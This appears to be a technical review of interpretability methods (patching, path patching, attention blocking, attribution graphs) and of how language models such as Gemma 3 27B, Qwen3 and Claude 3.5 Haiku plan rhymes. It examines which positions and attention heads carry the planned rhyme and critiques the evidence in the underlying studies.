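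Patching every head at every position needs a separate run for each. *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the output measure $M$ with respect to each head's output $h$:

$$\Delta M \approx (h' - h) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

The estimate is good for small changes in a smooth region, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that it can miss important components. This is partly because of the softmax. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. If a head attends almost entirely to the rhyme word, the estimated effect of changing that word's score is therefore small, even if a larger change would move all of the head's attention elsewhere.

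### Restricting a patch to one route

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one component, the sender, affects another, the receiver, excluding any effect that passes through heads in between. The receiver can be the final logits, or the query, key or value of a later head.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from the other prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the feed-forward layers respond.
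3. Record what the receiver's input becomes.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and measure the change in the output.

Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, the sender cannot affect the receiver through a third head. Researchers can choose a query, key or value as the receiver, which is how Wang and colleagues could tell that the S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend.

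Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized the technique to test whole explanations. An explanation is a list of the paths through the network that matter. The test feeds a different text into all the other paths, and if the list is right, the output should stay the same. They score the explanation by comparing two average changes in the output:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change when only the other paths get a different text}}{\text{change when all paths do}}$$

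The researchers applied this method to induction heads in a small model with two layers and no feed-forward layers. In the standard account, an induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head and its queries and values directly from the tokens. Those paths explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths that pass through first-layer heads reading the current token raised this to 48.6%, and letting the match cover three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also copies earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whether or not the context matches, and adding the paths for that behavior brought the total to 73.5%. The measure is strict, because errors on individual tokens can't cancel out, but the standard account still leaves out much of what the two heads do, even in a model this small.

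Ma and Rui use a two-stage version to test the route from the rhyme word through a set of heads at the line break to the second line:

1. Run the original couplet, but replace the residual stream at the rhyme word with the one from a couplet that has the other rhyme. Store the candidate heads' outputs at the line break.
2. Run the unmodified couplet, insert the stored outputs at the line break, and let the model write the second line.

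This is looser than Wang and colleagues' procedure, because the description of the first stage doesn't mention holding the other heads fixed. The new rhyme could reach a candidate head through the comma or through an earlier head at the line break. The two couplets in each of Ma and Rui's pairs differ only in the rhyme word. If the replacement at that word covers every layer, the first stage reproduces the run on the other couplet up to the line break, and the method reduces to ordinary patching of several heads. Whether the method isolates a route therefore depends on which layers the replacement covers.

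### Blocking attention between two positions

We can also stop a head from reading a particular position, rather than change what it writes. This is usually done by setting the score for that position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject this way in their study of factual recall. In the notation above, blocking removes $av$ for one position.

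Blocking attention to one token also raises the head's weights on the others, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. In the invented example from the start of this report, a head at "starving" had weights of 0.87 on "it", 0.12 on the newline and 0.02 on "carrot". If we block "it", the newline's weight rises to 0.88. If the newline also carries the rhyme, the head's output may hardly change, and "it" will look unimportant. If the newline carries unrelated information, the head will now write a large amount of that information, and any damage to the rhyme could come from this instead of from the loss of "it".

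Hanna and Ameisen avoid most of this problem. In their five heads, they shift attention from the end of the first line to the beginning-of-text token, an attention sink that also receives this attention when they suppress the features. This changes only two attention weights in each head, so it is a far narrower intervention than suppressing the features themselves.

A block can also fail because the information reaches the later token by another route. If some head copies the rhyme from "it" to the newline in layer 10, "starving" can still get the rhyme from the newline when all its attention to "it" is blocked. Researchers would then have to block attention to both positions to show that the model needs the first line's ending.

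### Why a head attends where it does

None of these methods explains an attention weight. Neither do attribution graphs, the feature diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude while holding attention weights fixed. An edge in such a graph gives the amount that one feature contributes to another. For two features at different positions, the contribution has to pass through attention heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the part that a single head $h$ carries as

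$$z_s \, z_t \, \left(d_t^\top \, W_O^h W_V^h \, d_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their directions in the residual stream, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. They call this quantity the head loading.

Freezing the attention weight $A^h_{ts}$ makes the contributions linear, so they add up, but it also means that no edge in the graph leads into the weight. If a feature made the head attend to the rhyme word by acting on the head's query or key, the graph doesn't connect that feature to the result through the weight. The graph can represent the $a(v'-v)$ term of the decomposition but omits both terms that contain $a'-a$. The original graphs also sum the contributions of all heads, so they don't show which head carried an edge.

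Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the "Sally" in the prompt to the output. This edge is correct but almost useless, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

To answer it, Kamath and colleagues decompose the attention score. Before the softmax, the score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, which is linear in each of the two vectors. They use sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders that reconstruct a vector instead of imitating a layer, to write each vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. The score then becomes a sum of terms of the form

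$$z_m z_n \; d_m^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, d_n$$

with one feature $m$ from the position that is reading and one feature $n$ from the position it reads, along with terms for the biases and errors. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features pull the head's attention to that position.

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms reflected a search for any name and a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for such names at "Sally", only where they enter the keys of the selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

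In another case, attention did almost all of the interesting computation. Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and for red it answers "No". The features at "banana" that fed into the answer were similarly generic in both cases, but different heads read them. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the color fits, and others when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer. A graph with frozen attention would show information flowing from "banana" in both cases, but not the comparison that produced the answer.

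The decomposition explains individual scores, but each weight depends on all the scores together. A score of 4 gives a weight of 0.87 when the competing positions score 2 and 0, but only 0.12 when they score 6 and 0. Explaining only the 4 may therefore miss the reason for the weight, which could be that a feature lowered another position's score. Kamath and colleagues can see such inhibitory terms, but they have to look for them by hand. Many models also use token positions to calculate the score, which the features don't capture. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes another way to split up scores, which also shows how much of each score the identified features leave unexplained.

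### Redundancy and self-repair

Patching or removing a head that matters can have no measurable effect, because other heads do the same thing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote. Suppose five heads carry the same rhyme and the model follows the majority. Patching any one of them changes nothing, so all five look irrelevant. Patching any three changes the rhyme completely, so those three look like the entire mechanism. Path patching can show that a set of paths is sufficient, but not that it is complete.

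The model may also compensate for the heads researchers alter, as when GPT-2 small's backup name movers took over from the originals. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop Claude from repeating "Sally". They suspected that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts attending to it. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

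*GIM* (2025) describes self-repair within a single head. Suppose two positions each have a score of 4 and a value worth 4 logits, and a third has a score of 0 and contributes nothing. The head gives the first two a weight of about 0.50 each and adds 3.96 logits in total. Lowering one of their scores to 0 raises the other's weight to 0.96, so the total falls by only about 0.03. Neither score seems to matter when tested alone. *GIM* argues that this undermines the usual measures of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. It also corrects for self-repair in the normalization. Removing one contribution can shrink the whole residual stream vector, and the normalization then enlarges what is left.

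A null result for a single head is weak evidence that the head does nothing, because other heads may stand in for it. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found no signal from any single head at the line break but a large one from five heads together. The three similar heads that McLaughlin and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 could also stand in for one another. Testing such heads as a group helps, though a group that is too large may include heads that work against each other.

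### Choosing what to measure

The size of a patch's effect depends on whether it is measured in logits, in probability or by the model's top choice. Suppose "light" and "sing" are the only candidates, and a patch lowers the advantage of "light" by 2 logits. If the advantage falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the probability of "light" drops from 97% to 82%, but it remains the top choice. If the advantage falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 73% to 27%, and the top choice changes. A top-1 measure, which records only the most likely word, would show no effect in the first case and a complete effect in the second.

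Real measurements diverge in the same way. Wang and colleagues added a second mention of the correct name to their sentences, which confuses GPT-2 small about which name to choose:

| | Original sentences | Correct name mentioned twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit difference | 3.55 | 1.23 |
| Average probability of the correct name | 49% | 36% |
| Wrong name scores higher | 0.7% | 23.4% |

The logit difference fell by about two thirds and the probability by about a quarter, while errors became more than 30 times as common.

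Logit differences are usually best for comparing heads, since the heads' direct contributions add up on that scale. But the choice of words limits what a difference can show. A head that carries "light" and one that carries only the sound "-ight" would both raise the logit of "light" relative to "sing" equally well. To tell them apart, we would have to compare "light" with "night".

Ma and Rui count finished rhymes instead. They have the model write the second line 20 times for each of five pairs of couplets and use a pronouncing dictionary to check how many lines end in the other rhyme family. This tests more directly whether the model writes a different rhyme. However, somewhat like a top-1 measure, it can miss small effects. A head that shifts the logits modestly may never change the rhyme by itself, which could be one reason why their single-head patches showed no effect. The dictionary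 also lacks some valid rhymes.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a patch's effect. If a patch makes the model better on half of the prompts and worse on the other half, the average change in its loss may be close to zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend metrics whose values can't cancel out, such as the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole probability distribution has moved and is never negative.

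### Control experiments

A patch might change the rhyme simply because it disturbs the model, whatever vector it inserts. Ma and Rui tested this at the rhyme word by replacing its vector with zeros and, separately, with a vector from the same position in an unrelated sentence about the weather. The model rarely, if ever, wrote the other rhyme after either replacement, so the effect of their real patches depends on what they insert, not just on the disruption.

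The standard control for a set of heads is to patch the same number of random heads. Most heads barely attend to the rhyme word, so almost any sensible selection should beat this control. Ma and Rui also tested what they call comma-control heads, presumably chosen for their attention to the comma next to the rhyme word. This comparison is stricter because it tests whether attending to a nearby position would be enough. They ran both controls at every set size, which matters because reporting only the best of many sizes gives the chosen heads an unfair advantage.

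The number of prompts limits how much such comparisons can establish. Ma and Rui sample 20 second lines from each of five pairs, but lines from the same pair are not independent. They therefore treat the pair as the unit when they estimate uncertainty, which leaves them with effectively five observations and wide intervals.

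## Where the planned rhyme is stored

An attention head can copy the rhyme to the end of the second line only from a position that already holds it. This is either the last word of the first line or, if earlier heads have copied the rhyme there, the line break. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, changing the activations at the line break changes the last word of the second line. In the other models researchers have tested, the same intervention has little or no effect.

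### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found an important part of the rhyming process for the carrot couplet at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise. In their graph, features at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it" or "eet", and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promote another group of features at the last position, which makes the model output "rabbit".

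To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The "green" feature responds to that word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled, so it is not specific to planning. They made this change at one position at a time, and the last word's probability changed only when they made it at the line break.

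This sweep locates the features for whole words. It doesn't show what changing the sound at "it" would do, and Maar and colleagues point out that the study did not analyze activations at the rhyme word. The graph starts at that word, so the line break can't be the only position that matters.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. At "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which suit a line ending in "a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

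The researchers then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light". One "rabbit" injection produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

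The 70% result shows that activations at the line break can determine the last word, but not how often Claude normally uses them this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or Claude may have improvised those rhymes.

The evidence from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, is weaker. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method for converting an activation into a plain English description. For one couplet, the description includes a plan to end the line with "rabbit". According to Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the couplet was the one about the carrot and the activation came from the line break. Like a successful probe, such a description suggests the information is present at the line break, but not that the model uses it.

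### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for planned rhymes in open models with a method that needs no transcoder. They chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each, 85 for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing. For a given layer and position, the vector from one family to another is the difference between their average activations, multiplied by 1.5:

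$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}_{\text{source}})$$

They added this vector at one position, had the model write 50 second lines for each test line, and counted how many ended in the target family. They did this for 20 pairs of families in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. (A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has had further training to follow requests.)

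Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct rhyme. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both versions of each. It worked in the middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information bypasses the line break, because later positions also read from the rhyme word's position, which steering at the line break does not change.

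The researchers tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, although it scored highest on planning when neither was. The paper describes the block as stopping all information from a token to later positions. If that were literally true, blocking the rhyme word would also have kept the rhyme from reaching the line break, and the couplet should have failed. The researchers presumably blocked attention only from the second line, in which case the model has two usable copies of the rhyme.

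A sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B shows the copy at the line break more directly. One of its layer 20 features responds to words that rhyme with "night". In 100 couplets with this rhyme, the feature was regularly active at the line break after the first line but not at the line break after the second, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break that follows them.

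The Gemma feature can also change the rhyme. For a first line ending in "softly weep", Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break, using the difference between this feature's direction and the direction of a feature for "-eep" words. The model switched to the "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines.

### A rhyme family or a particular word

The features in Claude represent particular words, but the evidence for the two Gemma models is mostly about rhyme families. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a vector that carried only the sound could not favor one over the other. Steering at the line break changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families can have.

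They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Claude. But the experiment is small. They computed the vectors using only prompts that led to the intended word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful of prompts for each word. The effect could also have looked weak because the right direction was poorly estimated.

In Gemma, a head that attends to the line break may therefore retrieve little more than the sound of the line's ending. A later component would then have to determine the word.

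### Decoding the rhyme and changing it

Ma and Rui compared probing with activation patching in 14 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice the size of any model in the steering study. They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. Each probe predicted the last word of the second line from the activations at one position and layer.

Similar probes trained on ordinary text served as a control. When predicting the token eight positions ahead, they did no better than guessing from token frequency. In the couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately. The models therefore represent something about the coming rhyme that they do not represent about arbitrary later words.

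To test whether this information simply accumulates throughout a couplet, Ma and Rui compared the line break with the next position, the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy between the two positions grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The gap was indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

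Each patching pair uses rhyme words that are close in meaning but belong to different rhyme families, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain", so a swap changes the rhyme but barely changes the topic. The prompts also included the first few words of the second line. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that", a successful patch from the "fear" version led the model to continue with "someone would appear".

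The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two rows summarize the other studies, whose measures are not comparable with these percentages.

| Model | Rhyme word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 (0–5) | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (9–23) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 (33–52) | 7 (3–14) |
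| Qwen3 8B | 53 (43–62) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 (53–72) | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 (67–83) | 1 (0–5) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59 (49–68) | 2 (1–7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87 (79–92) | 0 (0–4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 (70–86) | 0 (0–4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 (66–82) | 2 (1–7) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 (28–47) | 1 (0–5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 (69–85) | 0 (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (83–94) | 0 (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 (77–91) | 67 (57–75) |
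| Gemma 2 9B | steering works | steering works slightly less well |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no comparable test | injected word ends the line in 70% of cases |

Ma and Rui describe Gemma 3 27B as the only model in which the interval for the line break excludes zero, but their interval for Qwen3 0.6B, for example, starts at 3%. The rates in Qwen3 are small, though, and do not increase with model size, so they may well be chance hits. The intervals are also too narrow, because Ma and Rui treat 100 lines from five pairs of prompts as independent. The contrast between 67% in Gemma 3 27B and at most 7% in the other models still holds.

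Gemma 3 12B shows most clearly why it is risky to rely on probes. Probes decode the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the next position, but replacing all the activations at the line break did not change the rhyme in any of 100 attempts. The same patch at the rhyme word changed it in 90 of 100.

Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Tokenization doesn't seem to fully explain the difference either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine a comma and the newline after it into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, but the smaller Gemma 3 models don't use their separate newline token for the rhyme. The first lines that Maar and colleagues print as examples also end without a comma, so there was nothing to merge, yet steering at the line break still had no pronounced effect in Qwen3 or Llama 3. Ma and Rui leave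 open whether the difference comes from architecture or training.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) repeated the Claude study's position sweep in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Such sweeps need care. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin reports that he revised his analysis partly because reviewers commented on a structural bias in the position sweep.

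### The shift around layer 30

By patching one layer at a time, Ma and Rui also found that Gemma 3 27B moves the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Patches at the rhyme word were highly effective in early layers, but their effect dropped sharply around layer 30, where patches at the line break began to work. The line-break patches were most effective at layer 33, where they switched 63% of lines to the other rhyme.

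A patch after a given layer can affect other positions only through heads in later layers. At the rhyme word, an early patch replaces the rhyme before any head has copied it to the line break. A patch after layer 30 is too late because the line break already has the original rhyme. At the line break, an early patch has no effect because the activations contain no rhyme yet, and later heads will bring the original one from the rhyme word. A patch there after the transfer replaces the copy that the second line uses. The transfer therefore happens around layer 30, where the crossover occurs, and Ma and Rui attribute it to five heads in layers 28 and 30.

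The late drop at the rhyme word is compatible with the blocking experiment, in which Gemma 3 27B could rhyme without access to the line break, because the two experiments test different situations. Blocking removes one copy of the rhyme, and the model can still use the other. A late patch makes the copies disagree, and the model then uses the one at the line break in 63% of cases. The share is below 100%, which fits the suggestion that some information still comes directly from the rhyme word.

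In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patches at the rhyme word remained effective in every layer except the last, where they can't work because no head reads the result. Patches at the line break had almost no effect in any layer. Positions in the second line must therefore still be reading the rhyme word in late layers.

The 63% is uncertain, with an interval from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs range from 40% to 90%. The shift looks more certain. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering vectors from ten rhyme families, using 100 first lines for each. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect again moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines between layers 30 and 40. These rates may be higher because the vectors are 1.5 times the average difference between two rhymes, which makes their effect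 stronger than that of a real activation. Patching the comma between the two positions had almost no effect at any layer, so the model does not seem to store the rhyme there in between.

### The end of the first line in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen also report that Qwen3 stores the planned rhyme "at the end of the first line". This could mean the first line's last word or the token after it, since Qwen3 merges a comma and the following newline into one token.

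By their definitions, the features that guide where later heads read are active at the rhyme word. They call features "end-of-line features" if they respond most strongly just before a token containing a newline, and they look for these features at the last word of the first line. If that line ends in "stayed" and a comma, the comma and newline merge into one token, and the token before it is "stayed".

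They write that they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in their steering experiments, but they do not name the token. They probably mean the same position, since the end-of-line features are supposed to direct attention to the position of the rhyme features. This would agree with both other studies, which found the usable rhyme in Qwen3 at the rhyme word.

Their prompts also differ from those in the other studies. To collect second lines, they asked for only the next line of the couplet and put the first line at the end of the request. Qwen3's chat format puts special markers between the user's text and the model's answer, so no ordinary line break separates the two lines. If they kept this format for the steering, their results don't show whether Qwen3 would store a rhyme at a line break.

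### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

The experiments described so far concern forward planning, and it is less clear whether the models also plan backward. Maar and colleagues report backward planning in all 23 models, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in Qwen3's couplets, even with 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's, but the two groups reach different conclusions about Qwen3, mainly because they tested different things.

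Maar and colleagues use a regeneration test:

1. The model writes a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", after a first line that ends in "brick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick".
3. The model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" without knowing that the line has to rhyme.
4. They count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family.

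If the words before "trick" prepare for the rhyme, words that rhyme with "trick" should come up more often than by chance. The researchers estimate chance from how often the regenerated words fall into other rhyme families. All models scored above chance.

A shared theme is an alternative explanation. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, which makes a second line about light more likely even without planning. The steered version of the test mostly rules this out. When Maar and colleagues steered a model towards another rhyme, the first line stayed the same, but the regenerated words favored the new rhyme about as strongly as they had favored the old one. The steering vector could still carry some theme, because it is an average over lines ending in words like "night" and "light".

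Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features to steer models on 985 first lines. At the end of each first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added the features for a new rhyme at seven times their usual strength. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the resulting lines ended in a perfect rhyme with the new sound. Qwen3 14B rhymes only about 60% of the time without steering, so this effect is strong enough to show forward planning.

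The test for backward planning used the original second line and the steered one, each with its last word removed. The model completed both lines while still being steered towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words of the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have completed that line with the new rhyme more often than the original line. It did so about equally often for both.

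Steering did change the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen measured how long the steered line stayed identical to the original, and in the 8B and 14B models the two diverged earlier than random sampling alone would explain. Maar and colleagues also found that steering changes the model's predictions in the middle of the line. Both groups therefore agree that information about the rhyme reaches the intermediate words in larger models, but they disagree about whether it makes those words prepare for the rhyme better.

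The regeneration test is the more sensitive of the two, because it removes every other source of the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test leaves the steering on, which could hide a real difference. Suppose the original words would lead to the new rhyme 5% of the time and the steered words 15% of the time. If steering multiplies the odds of the new rhyme by 1,000, these become 98% and 99%. On other prompts, steering may fail and the first line's rhyme may win whichever words come before it. The average could then be 40% for both lines even though one of them prepares for the rhyme much better. (The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the steering is much stronger than the effect of the context.)

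A model can score above chance in the regeneration test with very little planning. If a line so far ends in "the day and the", the next word will probably be "night", even if the rhyme influenced only those last four words. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short-range planning in Qwen3 14B. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, the model sometimes produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But in only about 10% of the outputs, the model used the feature's word, adapted the words before it to fit, and remained coherent.

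Both results can therefore be right about Qwen3. The last few words of a line may favor the rhyme more often than chance, while the line as a whole does little to prepare for it. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines, with the first line deleted and the steering off, would show whether their test missed an effect.

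## Heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui found that the position controlling the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B shifts from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, so they searched for heads that link the two positions. They identified five routing heads, all of which work at the line break and read the last word of the first line. The link from the line break to the output needs other heads, which read the line break while the model writes the second line.

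### From single heads to a group of five

The researchers first patched one head at a time at the line break, in layers 27 to 45. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and they took this to mean that the rhyme does not depend on any single component. However, counting finished rhymes can miss small effects.

Ma and Rui then ranked the heads by their attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word, using runs on both couplets. Head 4 in layer 30 has a weight of 0.99, and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 have weights of 0.97 and 0.95, so these three attend to almost nothing else. The other two heads in the top five are head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28. Their weights are probably much lower, because Ma and Rui describe a second group of heads, in layers 28 to 36, with weights between 0.35 and 0.55.

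A head with an attention weight of 0.99 on the rhyme word attends very little to anything else. If the weight stays that high whether the line ends in "fright" or "fear", changing the rhyme can affect the head's output only through the content it copies.

Patching only the top one, two or three heads almost never changed the rhyme. Patching the top five switched 46% of second lines to the other rhyme, and the rate stayed about the same up to ten heads. The five heads reproduced 73% of the effect of replacing the entire residual stream at the line break, which switched 63% of lines at layer 33, the best single layer. The residual stream there includes everything the heads and feed-forward layers have written at the line break up to that point.

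### Following the rhyme from "fright" to the line break

Ma and Rui then applied their two-stage path patching to these heads. For the fright/fear pair, they first replaced the residual stream at "fright" with the one from "fear" and stored the five heads' outputs at the line break. In the second stage, they inserted those outputs into the unmodified "fright" couplet and had the model continue after "and hoped that". Every later position can still attend to "fright" in this run, so the inserted outputs have to outweigh any information the model gets directly from that word.

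| Heads patched at the line break | Lines with the other rhyme | Relative to the 63% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 57% | 90% |
| Top 6 to 9 | 44–57% | 70–90% |
| Top 10 | 47% | 75% |
| Top 15 | 32% | 51% |
| Random heads, any number | 0% | 0% |
| Comma-control heads, any number | 0% | 0% |

Patching feed-forward layers at the line break also never changed the rhyme, though with 100 lines per test, the true rate could be as high as 4%. Feed-forward layers could not have moved the rhyme to the line break anyway, but the test also shows that their outputs alone are not enough to change it. They may still process what the heads deliver, because the later feed-forward layers respond to the inserted content in the head experiments.

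The stricter procedure had a larger effect than simple patching (57% against 46%), which is odd. If the first stage covers every layer, the two procedures are the same experiment and the gap is due to chance. Assuming 100 lines for each rate, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, even if all the lines are independent. The two rates average about 82% of the reference.

### What the jump from three heads to five could mean

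The three heads that read the rhyme word most strongly had almost no effect, but adding two more, which probably read it less, switched about half of the lines. This could happen even if all five contribute equally. Suppose each head adds 1 logit to the rhyme it carries, and everything else in the model favors the original rhyme by 4.7 logits, partly because later heads can still read "fright" directly. When $k$ of the five heads carry the new rhyme, its advantage is $k - (5-k) - 4.7$ logits:

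| Heads carrying the new rhyme | Its advantage in logits | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.7 | 0.3% |
| 3 | −3.7 | 2% |
| 4 | −1.7 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 57% |

These numbers show that a steady change in logits can look like a jump when we count finished rhymes. I chose them to fit the result, so they are not evidence that the heads work this way.

Another possibility is that the last two heads, head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28, carry most of the rhyme information, while the three strongest readers may mainly carry the word's meaning or grammatical role. In that case, patching only the last two would work about as well as patching all five.

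The model may also compensate for small patches. Some heads in layers 31 to 36 also read the rhyme word and keep delivering "fright" to the line break unless the researchers patch them too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar problem with induction heads in GPT-2-large. Ablating the five strongest removed only 3.6% of the model's gain from seeing a random sequence twice, while ablating a group of 184 removed 108.5%.

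Testing all 31 combinations of one or more of the five heads in Gemma, and measuring logits as well as finished rhymes, would greatly help distinguish between these explanations.

### Why fifteen heads can do less than five

The decline at ten heads may not be real, because 47% is within the range for five to nine heads. The 32% at fifteen heads is more suggestive of a decline, although it comes from the same five pairs of couplets.

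The effect of patching should rise again somewhere between fifteen heads and all of them. Replacing the output of every head in every layer at the line break with its output from the "fear" couplet would recreate that couplet's entire residual stream there, because the newline token is the same in both couplets and the feed-forward layers would respond in the same way. Ma and Rui replaced the entire residual stream at the line break directly, and this switched 67% of lines.

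If the dip at fifteen is real, it must depend on which heads are in the set. Some of the added heads may lower the score of the rhyme they read, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do with names. After reading "fear", such a head would lower the scores of words like "appear". The heads that normally offset this effect might be outside the set and still carry "fright". Patching the added heads without the top five would help check this.

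### How far the evidence supports 90%

The paper's abstract states that the five heads recover about 90% of the "rhyme-routing capacity" at the line break. This figure is the highest rate in the path-patching sweep divided by the best rate for a single layer. Dividing by the 67% rate from patching all layers lowers it to 85%. Simple patching of the same five heads gives 73% when divided by the best single-layer rate.

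Sampling error makes the recovered fraction even less certain, because there are only five pairs (doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear). Even if the 57% were exact, dividing it by the ends of the reference's interval (48% and 78%) would give anything from 73% to 119%. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the interval for the recovered fraction extends past 100%. They estimated their intervals by resampling the pairs 10,000 times, but there are only 126 distinct ways to draw five pairs with replacement from five, so more resampling would not make up for having so few couplets.

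Recovery can exceed 100% without indicating an error. Ma and Rui note that replacing the whole residual stream can also insert conflicting context, in which case replacing only a few heads might work better. For the same reason, a recovery of 90%, which is a ratio of two success rates, does not mean that nine tenths of the rhyme information passes through these heads.

The contrast between 57% and zero is much more convincing. On these pairs, the five heads can clearly change the rhyme, while random heads and comma-control heads can't. Ma and Rui chose their heads by attention rather than by effect, which limits the selection bias, but they chose five as the best set size after seeing the results. A good further test would select the heads on one set of couplets and patch them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses such a design for copying tasks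 in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, with matched control heads. Ma and Rui also note that a larger collection of couplets could reveal whether different rhymes depend on different heads.

All of these experiments insert a new rhyme through the five heads, so they test whether the heads are sufficient to change the rhyme. To test whether the heads are necessary, researchers could replace the rhyme everywhere at the line break except in these heads' outputs. If the second line still switched to the new rhyme, other heads would be able to transfer it without these five.

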